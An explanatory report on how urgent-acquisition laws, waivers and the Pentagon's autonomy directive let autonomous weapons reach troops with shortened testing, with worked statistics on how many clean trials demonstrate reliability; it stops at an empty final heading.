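# How wartime urgency and fast buying shorten the testing of autonomous weapons

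## What testing an autonomous weapon involves

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once it is activated. Like other weapons, it usually goes through years of tests before troops rely on it. Engineers look for faults while they build it, soldiers or sailors try it in conditions meant to resemble combat, and officials use the results to decide whether to buy it in quantity. In war, or when a government believes war is close, officials shorten this process because troops go without the weapon while it is being tested. What they lose depends on the purpose of each stage they shorten.

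### From remote control to independent targeting

The definition of an autonomous weapon used here comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a standing directive that covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The first version, in 2012, defined them as weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 revision dropped only the word "human", as the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. Other governments have not agreed on a definition of their own, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026).

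The American wording may change too, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande and published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a lighter revision.

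The definition depends on who picks the target. Most of the drones in Ukraine are clearly not autonomous, because a pilot watches a video feed and steers the aircraft all the way to the target by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Some drones add terminal guidance, which keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has chosen if the link fails. Links fail often because both armies use electronic warfare, which jams or deceives radio links, satellite navigation and sensors. A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, since a person still chose the target. Automatic target recognition goes further by using software to find and classify possible targets in the image. The drone is still semi-autonomous if a person then chooses among them, but it is an autonomous weapon if the software chooses and attacks.

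It is hard to establish how many drones have crossed that line. Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that all the unmanned systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything for itself and name Russia's V2U as the closest, but later in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The difference between a drone that waits for confirmation and one that does not may be a few lines of software, which outsiders cannot see.

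The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" on several points. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or seek the operator's input. It must also be designed to keep both the likelihood and the consequences of failure low. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a four-star general who believed in 2021 that it required one.

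### The stages of a test programme

Developmental testing comes first, while engineers are still building the system. The manufacturer and government test teams share the work, mostly on government ranges. They look for faults and check that the system meets its specification, for instance in range, endurance or accuracy. For autonomous weapons, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees the testing standards and assesses the risk of failures.

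In live-fire testing under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, testers fire munitions like those an enemy would probably use at a vehicle or platform carrying its own fuel and explosives. Their main aim is to learn what would happen to the people using the vehicle or platform. They also fire new missiles and munitions at realistic targets to learn whether the weapons do the damage they should. The survivability requirement applies to major systems with features that protect their users, so a cheap drone with nobody aboard would normally fall outside it unless the defense secretary designated it, but a missile programme would still have to demonstrate lethality.

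Ordinary military users then operate the system in operational testing. The statute, as Steckler quotes it, calls for field tests "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the system is effective and suitable for them. Each service has its own operational testing organisation, separate from the office buying the weapon. Unrealistic tests can overstate how well a system works. In 2015 the Navy made a quick assessment of a radar on the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter meant for ships, but flew the helicopter only from land. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, warned that the result might be overly optimistic.

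The decision on full production comes last. Until then, the factory builds at a low rate, enough to supply the tests and keep the production line running. The law on live-fire testing bars the systems it covers from exceeding that rate until the testing is complete and Congress has the report. It also requires the tests to happen early enough for engineers to correct the design. In a normal major programme, operational testing also comes before the full-production decision. Senior acquisition officials make that decision, and the testers supply evidence but cannot veto it.

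The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the operational and live-fire test plans of major programmes, and of others that it or the defense secretary designates. It then gives the secretary and Congress its own assessment of the results. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025), by the watchdog group POGO, Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests. The report adds that Congress extended the law to live-fire testing in 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle. In May 2025 the secretary cut the office's staff by more than half.

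### Reliable, effective, safe, predictable

People use these words loosely and can mistake a test result on one of them for a result on all four. Reliability is the chance that a system does its intended job for a stated time in stated conditions. Suppose an autonomous drone's job is to search a square of ground for tanks. If it launches, reaches the square, finds a tank and dives on it in 95 of 100 trial flights, it is reliable in those conditions.

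Suppose the enemy now sets out inflatable tanks, and half of the drone's dives hit these decoys. The trial figure of 95 percent is still correct, but the drone has lost about half its effectiveness. Effectiveness is how well a weapon accomplishes its mission in combat, against an opponent and with ordinary users.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to friendly forces, civilians or others. The drone is unsafe if it will also attack a friendly tank, or a burnt-out hull with medics beside it, even if such cases are so rare that they barely change the mission figures. Predictability is whether the people using the drone can tell beforehand what it will do in a given situation. If it attacks a tank in the morning and ignores the same tank at dusk, and nobody in the unit can explain why, it is unpredictable however good its average performance. A predictable drone can still be extremely dangerous,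 for example if it attacks every warm vehicle without exception.

The Department of Defense lists reliability, effectiveness and suitability separately in its summary of what a weapon must demonstrate under the directive. Suitability means whether a unit can operate the weapon, supply it and keep it working.

### Why autonomy is harder to test

When a pilot flies the drone, testers can concentrate on the aircraft, the link and the warhead, and rely on the pilot to tell a wreck from a working tank. When software makes that judgment, they have to test it too, and the number of situations grows very quickly. Ten types of vehicle, in five kinds of weather, at four times of day, from six angles and in three states of damage, make 3,600 scenes. Road traffic is an easier problem, yet Waymo, the driverless taxi company, keeps its cars to roads it has validated, fits them with sensors no small drone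 could lift, and still employs remote staff to help when a car meets something difficult. Small drones also carry small computers. Steckler reports that the best object-detection software performs roughly 30 percent worse on such hardware than in its laboratory version, so testers learn too little about the drone by testing the laboratory version.

The enemy also deliberately changes what the weapon's cameras see. US Marines once fooled a camera that used AI to spot intruders by approaching it under cardboard boxes or disguised as trees. In Ukraine, both armies set out decoys made of plywood or inflatable material, dig fake bunkers and wear cloaks that mask body heat. Testers can copy the tricks they know about, but passing a test against last year's decoys is weak evidence that a system will handle next year's. An opponent who has captured a few drones can also experiment on them. Unlike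 the weather, an enemy adapts to the system, which is the main reason a good test score goes out of date faster for a vision system than for an engine.

Militaries have little data to check the software against. Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, but no army has anything similar for the battlefields it may have to fight on. The US military mostly cannot use the data it does record. In 2024 the manager of an Army programme meant to supply trusted AI said the data were scattered and unlabelled. Simulation can help make up for the shortage. RAND's *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (Fox et al., 2004) found that simulation had reduced the risk of live tests and often their length, but that in many programmes the models were not good enough to justify skipping those tests. Simulators have improved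 a great deal since then, but they still have to imitate places and opponents of which there may be few recordings.

After a software update, the fielded weapon may no longer behave like the one that was tested. When engineers retrained driverless cars on crash data, for example, the cars' evasive manoeuvres became so violent that they caused more crashes. Testers look for such faults with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a software change to see whether anything that worked has broken. The directive requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational test, and new senior approval when new algorithms take an autonomous weapon substantially outside what officials approved before. If a drone's makers revise its software every few weeks, testers cannot repeat a months-long test campaign after each revision, so someone has to choose which tests to repeat.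 Fox and colleagues found "almost universal concern" about testing software-heavy systems as early as 2004, when far less of a weapon's behaviour depended on software that had learned from data.

Testing also has to cover the operator. A person who trusts the software too much will let a bad attack go ahead, and one who trusts it too little will leave it switched off. A defense official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The captain may well have been right, but the ship could not benefit from the update, however good, until it was installed. Engineers cannot measure this trust in a lab. They need ordinary crews, time to train them, and enough trials for the crews to see the system fail as well as succeed.

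### What testing costs

The usual figures for the cost of testing still come from a 2004 RAND study, which put it at about 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, counting both contractors' and government work. The study drew mainly on programmes that had finished development in roughly the previous ten years, none of them autonomous weapons in the present sense, and it left out overhead and construction at government test ranges. The shares had stayed roughly constant for decades, probably because the extra testing that more complicated weapons needed offset the savings from better methods. RAND also found that most spending on tests falls late in development, when other work has already run over budget and behind schedule, so managers look to testing to recover money and time. They face this pressure even in peacetime, and war adds to it.

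The MQ-8C Fire Scout gives an idea of how long testing takes. It is a larger successor to the MQ-8B, built on a commercial Bell 407 helicopter, and carries cameras and other sensors to find and mark targets. It has no weapons of its own, so the directive on autonomy does not apply to it and its testers did not face the questions about target selection. The programme began in 2011 with an urgent operational need, which is a commander's formal statement that a missing capability threatens lives or a mission now. The Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft first flew a year later.

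The pace then slowed. The Department of Defense (2019) counted more than 1,350 flight hours of developmental testing. Operational testing ran from April 2018 to March 2019, on land and aboard the USS Coronado, with 35 flights and 192 hours of operation. On June 28, 2019, eight years after the urgent request, the Navy declared the aircraft operational, and NAVAIR's *MQ-8C Fire Scout achieves initial operational capability* announced that fleet operations and training could begin.

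The operational test accounted for less than one of those eight years. In September 2019 DOT&E reported that the MQ-8C was not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not able to survive cyberattack. The aircraft flew through cloud and light rain without trouble, and the crew never lost the control link. But the aircraft and its separate video link were unreliable, the camera's pictures were poor, and the operators had too much to do. The Navy had not waited for these findings before buying the aircraft, and by the end of that fiscal year it had finished buying all 38.

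A series of accidents grounded the Fire Scout fleet for months in 2020. The Navy was already working on a later version with the maritime search radar that the first one lacked. DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout* records that testers stopped work on this version in March 2024 before completing the approved plan. Based on the data it had, DOT&E judged the version neither effective nor suitable. It asked for no more tests because the Navy was already getting rid of the aircraft.

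## The legal routes to early fielding and what each lets a programme skip

The Fire Scout's slow progress showed that an urgent request does not by itself make a programme fast. American law gives officials several ways to speed one up. These routes differ in who has to sign, what that person has to find, how long the permission lasts and which tests the programme can skip. Some require an emergency, while others are open in peacetime to any project that meets their criteria. An autonomous weapon also has to satisfy the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which has its own exception for emergencies.

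### Urgent acquisition

Section 3601 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, gives the broadest power to drop tests. The Pentagon calls its version of these procedures the urgent capability acquisition pathway and uses it for equipment it can field within about two years. A commander's urgent operational need is enough to start a purchase, but setting laws aside requires a written finding that only the defense secretary or the deputy secretary can sign.

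The finding must rest on one of three grounds. The first is that a gap in equipment has caused combat casualties or is likely to. The second is that a gap affects a current or anticipated operation and threatens loss of life or the failure of a critical mission. The third covers serious harm from cyberattacks. Because the second ground includes anticipated operations, the secretary can use it before any fighting starts.

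The secretary then puts a senior official in charge, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. Spending under each ground is capped at $200 million a year. That is tight for large equipment (the Navy's Fire Scout contract alone was larger), but it would pay for 4,000 small drones at $50,000 each. The statute sets no expiry date for a finding, but the Pentagon cannot use this authority to sustain the equipment for more than two years.

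The official can waive laws and regulations on requirements, testing, production, fielding and contracting after determining in writing that they would unnecessarily impede the purchase. This power covers any provision about the "research, development, test, and evaluation" of the equipment, which is broad enough to include both the operational-testing law and the live-fire law. The official cannot waive civil or criminal penalties, the laws on spending public money, or the requirements of section 3601 itself.

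That last exception preserves one test, an operational assessment that Section 3601 requires under procedures prescribed by DOT&E. The section also requires that the person who decides on deployment be told of any way the equipment falls short of the original request. An assessment can be much less than full operational testing. The statute does not specify a number of flights or a standard of realism, so a few days on a range could satisfy it if DOT&E's procedures allowed that.

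Congress also barred the Pentagon from requiring that a deficiency found in the assessment determine whether a weapon is deployed. The official can still reject a bad weapon, but no result automatically stops deployment. There is a good reason for this, since troops may be much better off with a flawed jammer than with none, and a fixed pass mark would keep it from them. But the same rule covers weapons that attack the wrong targets, which may leave troops worse off than if they had no weapon.

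A separate law for US Special Operations Command is stricter about known deficiencies. Under this law too, a deficiency cannot automatically decide the matter, but the commander must determine that it is acceptable for reasons of national security. Section 3601 does not require anyone to accept a deficiency this explicitly. The command also cannot buy more than the number set for low-rate production or spend more than $50 million a year under this law.

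The Pentagon must notify Congress of a casualty or cyber finding within 15 days. For a finding about a current or anticipated operation, it must do so at least 10 days before the finding takes effect. The notice must identify the equipment, the expected cost and the source of the money. It does not have to list the tests that the official waived, so a committee has to ask for that information.

Britain's nearest equivalent is the urgent operational requirement, which the Ministry of Defence used heavily for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It covers equipment for a particular operation, and the Treasury has usually paid for it from its reserve instead of the defence budget. It is a ministry procedure, without an American-style statute listing the laws an official may waive. Britain also has no counterpart to DOT&E that reports to Parliament on individual weapons. The amount of testing an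 urgent purchase gets therefore depends mostly on the ministry's own safety and acceptance rules.

### Proven technology and the ways round it

Section 3601's ordinary conditions are a poor fit for weapons with new autonomy. The equipment should be ready to field in two to 24 months, need no substantial development, use proven, available technology, and suit a fixed-price contract. An armoured truck such as the MRAP fits these conditions well because it is built from known engines, axles and steel. An autonomous drone's airframe and camera may have flown for years, but if the software that chooses targets is new, the riskiest part of the weapon is unproven.

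The conditions are easy to avoid, however. The secretary can make exceptions, and equipment also qualifies without meeting them if the Pentagon could develop or buy it through rapid prototyping or rapid fielding, two quicker pathways in the next section of the code. A weapon that qualifies this way can still get the test waivers if the secretary or deputy makes one of the three urgent findings.

Section 3601 also lets the secretary spend up to $50 million a year to start a rapid project immediately for a "compelling national security need". But the power to waive testing laws depends on the three urgent findings, so a project that has only this money must still follow those laws.

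A law from December 2023 suits new autonomous technology better than either. It lets the civilian head of a military department, such as the secretary of the Navy, begin urgent development lasting up to a year to exploit an emerging technology or answer an emerging threat. The defense secretary has to approve, and such projects together cannot cost more than $100 million a year. The department head can then waive testing rules just as the official under section 3601 can. The project has to move to a regular acquisition pathway or a funded programme within a year, extendable once by another year.

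### The middle tier and the software pathway

Section 3602 of the U.S. Code creates the middle tier of acquisition, for projects meant to take two to five years. A programme can use it without a finding that lives are at risk. The acquisition chief of each service can make the decisions or delegate them. The rapid prototyping path is for new technology and aims to field, within five years, a prototype that units can try in an operational environment and then keep using. The rapid fielding path is for proven technology, with production starting within six months and fielding complete within five years.

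The middle tier saves time mainly on paperwork. Officials have to approve a requirement within six months, and projects are exempt from two of the Pentagon's main rulebooks, on setting requirements and on acquisition. The middle tier gives no blanket power to waive tests. A programme manager can seek a quick waiver of a regulation that causes delay and adds little, but has to ask Congress to waive a statute. The project has to include some evaluation of how the equipment performs.

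A project can still avoid a full operational test if it never reaches the full-production decision, which normally requires one. Once a service has fielded a system, the service's acquisition chief can extend prototyping and fielding for any number of further periods, each meant to last five years. Troops could rely on a weapon for a decade while it was still officially a prototype. This may be the easiest way to field new autonomy with little independent testing, because nobody has to declare an emergency.

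The software pathway, in section 3603, covers both ordinary applications and the software inside weapons. A project should show that its software is viable for operational use within a year of first spending money, and then deliver updates at least once a year. Such software, along with certain related hardware, does not count as a major programme unless a senior acquisition official designates it as one. DOT&E therefore does not have to approve the project's test plans unless the project is under its oversight.

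Updates matter more for autonomous weapons than for most equipment, since an update can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one. The directive on autonomy requires a senior review of that change, whichever pathway the software came through. But the programme office has to recognise that it has made the change. An office that describes its update as better target recognition may not realise, or may not want to acknowledge, that the drone now picks its own targets.

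### What the autonomy directive lets the deputy secretary waive

Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver. The Department of Defense did not define that phrase in its 2023 directive or limit how long a waiver lasts.

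The waiver lets a programme skip the two approvals by senior officials and the checks each one requires. Before development, the officials normally check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the plan for testing is adequate. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

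The waiver does not cover the separate part of the directive that requires developmental and operational testing on every acquisition pathway. Formally, an urgent weapon still needs its tests, and the deputy secretary has only excused the programme from showing the results to the senior reviewers. But a programme office in a hurry has less reason to test thoroughly if nobody senior will ask to see the data.

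Section 3601 may be broader than the directive's own waiver because it lets the official in charge set aside any "regulation" on testing. If a Pentagon directive counts as a regulation, the official could also waive the directive's testing requirement, but neither text makes clear whether it counts.

A programme that receives a waiver must still undergo legal review, but that requirement is less well protected than before. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, expressly excluded legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version dropped those words, so the deputy secretary can now waive the senior officials' duty to verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military departments to ensure that the reviews take place and address the law of war.

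Human Rights Watch called the urgent-need waiver a significant loophole that the 2023 version carried over from 2012. There is little evidence of how often officials have used it. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this meant either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did.

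Congress has since required the defence secretary to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The report must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last. Its main part must be unclassified, but the secretary can add a classified annex.

Many weapons need no waiver because the directive exempts them from the senior review. The largest exemption for autonomous weapons covers those that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may target only objects, such as missiles or drones, not people. The reason, according to the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, is that militaries have had such systems for decades and the existing reviews are sufficient to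 keep them safe. The exemption treats all these weapons alike, though that reasoning is more persuasive for a ship's gun that shoots at fast objects coming straight towards it than for a drone that searches for targets with newly trained software.

### One interceptor, two routes

A hypothetical small interceptor drone is designed to protect an American base abroad. A soldier launches it when radar detects an attack. Its software searches part of the sky and picks out an incoming drone, and the interceptor flies into it with a small explosive charge. The soldier can call it off but does not choose the target, so it is an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer has flown it 60 times, in daylight, against its own practice drones.

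Suppose that attack drones have already killed soldiers at the base. The deputy secretary signs a casualty finding, and the official in charge waives the testing rules and awards a contract two weeks later. Section 3601 still requires an assessment, so a test team spends a week with the interceptor on a range. The team finds that at dusk the interceptor sometimes chases the base's own quadcopters. The official reads the team's report and deploys the interceptor anyway, with an order to keep friendly drones on the ground during an attack.

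Suppose instead that nobody has died and the Army takes the same interceptor through rapid prototyping. The Army has up to five years, so there is time for proper tests, and the testing laws still apply. After a successful demonstration, the Army leaves several hundred prototypes with its units and begins another five-year period.

| Test or check | Urgent acquisition | Rapid prototyping |
|---|---|---|
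| Developmental flights in poor light and bad weather, against many types of drone | Missed if the official waives the rules | Still required |
| Weeks of use by ordinary soldiers, with jamming and friendly drones nearby | Missed before deployment, with a short assessment instead | Still required by the directive, but with no production decision to force a date |
| Live-fire trials of the explosive charge | Missed if the official waives them, or if the law does not cover so small a weapon | Missed only if the law does not cover so small a weapon, or Congress waives it |
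| DOT&E approval of the full test plan | Missed | Missed unless someone puts the project under DOT&E's oversight |
| Senior review of the autonomy | Not required for base defence | Not required for base defence |
| Legal review | Still required | Still required |

Software updates may also escape the directive's specific rules on retesting a changed weapon, because those rules apply only after its initial operational test. If the interceptor never has that test, the rules may never apply, although the Army still has a general duty to watch for changes that call for more testing. The 2012 version explicitly required a regression test after changes, while the 2023 version calls for the best available methods and leaves DOT&E to direct much of the further testing.

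The base-defence exemption also depends on how troops use the interceptor. If a unit takes it forward to protect soldiers in open country, the exemption probably no longer applies, and the commander would need the senior approvals or a waiver. In the middle of a battle, the unit may well use it without either.

Urgent acquisition drops more tests, but it requires a signed finding about a specific danger and has a spending cap. Rapid prototyping formally requires more of the tests, but it can continue for years without anyone having to justify the urgency. The written waivers and the assessment report are therefore much better evidence of how much testing a weapon received than the name of the route.

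### What changed in 2026

An interceptor like this one would now benefit from a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28 and released on October 2. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who review counter-drone requests must treat delay as an operational risk. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) adds that they should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable systems, and grant interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates the risk is low or manageable. If they refuse a request, they must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

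The memorandum leaves testing in place, and parts of it are sensible. It bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A second review would probably add little for a jammer that the Army and the Navy use in the same way. But if an interceptor's makers retrain its software every month, whether it is reviewed again depends largely on who decides what counts as a material change. The memorandum also puts more pressure on a reviewer who wants to refuse, because the written reasons go to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use.

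*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes narrower changes made in a corrected copy dated November 5. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel, rather than to a deputy general counsel for a group of drone programmes. The correction also removed a line saying that this deputy would help coordinate a "fielding review". The Pentagon did not immediately explain why. The deletion does not show that officials have stopped reviewing weapons before fielding.

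The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set an early September deadline for revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, though it could have issued one without releasing it, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year, which CSIS noted is the first fixed schedule it has had.

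The president's memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter revision. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires rigorous testing and asks for standard test methods for AI. It does not mention the urgent-need waiver, so the Pentagon can widen it, narrow it or leave it alone. In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy would manipulate these weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a defense official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text contains no such requirement.

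*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill, completed on June 10, would write the directive's senior review into law and set criteria for testing. The bill would also require the Pentagon to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and DOT&E to ensure that the weapons worked as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

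The House committee's version mostly required the Pentagon to update the directive and left it more discretion. Both texts were still committee drafts that summer, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law. If they did, the deputy secretary could no longer waive the senior review under the directive alone. But section 3601 lets an official waive laws on testing as well as regulations, so unless Congress also barred such waivers, an official could still use an urgent finding to waive the new testing requirements.

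## How much testing is enough when delay costs lives

An official deciding whether to waive a test has to weigh what testers would probably learn from the extra trials against how many people would die during the delay. Statisticians can work out much of what the trials would teach from a short formula, but the deaths are harder to estimate. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) reviewed 25 years of Pentagon attempts to answer that question. It concluded that no single approach could answer it and rated progress on autonomous systems as minimal.

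### What a run of clean trials proves

If a drone fails on a fraction p of its flights, it has a 1 − p chance of succeeding on any one of them. If the flights are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want n to be large enough that a drone this bad would rarely produce a clean run. For confidence C, they set that chance equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

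To rule out a failure rate of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers divide ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.9 (−0.1054), where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is 28.4, which they round up, so they need 29 flights without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, 80% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 20 | 32 | 59 | 90 |
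| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 16,100 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

The formula can also be used to calculate which failure rates a given number of flights without a failure would rule out. Twenty such flights rule out only rates above about 14 percent. The Navy's operational test of the MQ-8C had 35 flights, which would have ruled out only rates above about 8 percent even if all had gone perfectly.

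The 95 percent confidence level means that a drone exactly at the limit would pass the test about one time in 20. It is not the chance that a particular drone is good, which also depends on how good its designers' drones usually are.

A good drone can easily fail a test that allows no failures. A drone that fails once in 200 flights fails half as often as a 1-in-100 requirement allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. If the testers allow four failures, they need 913 flights for the same confidence, and this drone still has only about an even chance of passing. A programme that plans for exactly 299 flights will probably see a failure even if its drone is this good, and its managers will be tempted to explain the failure away.

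Testers also need to record what kind of failure they saw. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) modelled software that decides when a driverless car's safety system should step in, and that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their model, a cautious assessor who knew only that one failure had occurred could regain confidence after enough further clean runs, but an equally cautious assessor who knew which kind of failure it was might never do so, because good software might almost never make that mistake. In a drone, the equivalent errors are attacking a friendly tank and ignoring an enemy one. If the test log lists both as "mission failure", the official who reads it may be far too confident.

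The amount of testing required becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) estimates that, with a safety factor of two, a driverless car would need about 844 million failure-free miles to show it was twice as safe as a human driver. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* gives a range of hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take existing test fleets decades or even centuries.

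### When clean trials stop counting

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match those of real use, and the software stays the same, but all three assumptions can fail in wartime.

Trials are not independent if they share a cause of failure. If testers make 300 flights over ten days, and a fault depends entirely on the day's weather, the flights count as only ten trials and rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. Failures can also cluster in combat, where one jammer can cut off every drone in a valley. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for such clusters by giving the software a separate probability of failing again immediately after a failure.

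In a new theatre, snow, unfamiliar vehicles or a different style of roof may cause errors in software that worked well on a desert range. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, warn that small and sometimes undetectable changes in input can alter an AI system's output. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and threats at "billions to trillions".

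Testers do not have to try every combination. If they draw trials at random from the mix that troops will meet, the formula gives a limit on the average failure rate. But if a friendly tank in fog makes up one encounter in 500, 299 random trials have a 55 percent chance of not including it. The enemy also chooses conditions deliberately, and will repeat any that make the drone fail.

Strictly speaking, an update resets the count of clean trials to zero, though engineers can reasonably keep the evidence on a motor or battery that the update does not affect. The case for keeping evidence on a retrained vision system is weaker, because retraining can change its response to any image. If a company updates that system every two weeks and flies 20 trials of each version, it can never use those trials alone to rule out failure rates below about 14 percent, however many flights it makes over the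 year.

### Getting more from fewer live trials

Simulation can cover far more situations than live flights. The Department of Defense suggests running software through as many as trillions of simulated scenarios, then using a few realistic live tests to check the simulation. It also recommends government-owned simulators, so that a developer's interests do not shape the results. Some autonomy software behaves realistically only when the simulation runs in real time, so those simulations cannot be sped up without losing realism.

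In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) corrected a simulator's errors by running some robot trials twice, once with a real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. They used the difference in results to adjust a much larger set of simulations. For example, a drone might succeed in 97 percent of 10,000 simulated flights. If 50 of those flights are also flown with a real drone, and the success rate for those 50 is 96 percent in simulation but 88 percent in reality, the 8-point gap is subtracted from 97 to give a corrected estimate of 89 percent.

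The method reduced the number of real trials the researchers needed by 20 to 25 percent. That is useful, but a test requiring 299 flights would still require roughly 230. In one of their examples, the simulator differed so much from reality that it did not help at all. A simulator of an enemy's jamming may well have the same problem.

Sequential testing also saves trials, because testers check the evidence after each one and stop when it is strong enough. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Binary Success* to compare pairs of robot control programs, and needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than with a fixed batch. Part of the saving came from giving partial credit, so a robot that nearly finished a task scored higher than one that never moved.

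A drone maker could use sequential testing to choose between two versions of its software. But the method cannot reduce the number of flights needed to show that failures are rare. Any test that accepts a drone after fewer than 299 flights without a failure will pass a drone with a 1 percent failure rate more than 5 percent of the time. Sequential testing is better at rejecting bad drones early, because a drone that fails on 10 percent of its flights will, on average, first fail on its tenth flight.

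Testers need to choose their stopping rule in advance. *AnyRank* (2026) warns that stopping at will can produce too many false positives unless testers correct for it. A manager who needs 29 clean flights in a row might restart the count after each failure. A drone that fails on a tenth of its flights has about a 5 percent chance of passing on any one attempt, but a 38 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Restarting is legitimate only if engineers have fixed something in between.

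Assessors can use earlier data through Bayesian statistics, starting with a belief about the failure rate and updating it after each trial. The starting belief matters most when there are few trials. After 20 clean flights, an assessor who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely is 66 percent sure that the drone fails less than once in 20 flights. Another who also counts an older model's record as 100 clean flights is 99.8 percent sure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that such assumptions can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning" when there are few or no failures.

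Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a more cautious way to reuse old evidence. In their example, 1,000 clean winter runs by a driverless car supported a claim about its summer safety as strongly as about 120 clean summer runs would. Extra winter runs helped less and less, and no number of them could raise confidence beyond a limit set by the starting assumptions.

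Even that exchange rate depended on unchanged software and an assessor who was already 90 percent confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. An army that moves a drone from a training range to a war has good reason to expect worse conditions, so it should give the old flights much less weight.

The case for combining data on the same weapon from different stages of testing is stronger. Wojton and colleagues reported large gains from doing so, especially in estimates of reliability, but not every programme had made full use of it. Programmes often have old test cases too, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that these often do not match the mix of conditions in which a system will operate. The Department of Defense acknowledges a similar weakness in projecting past improvement forward, because most models of reliability growth ignore changes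 in the environment.

### Comparing delay with failure

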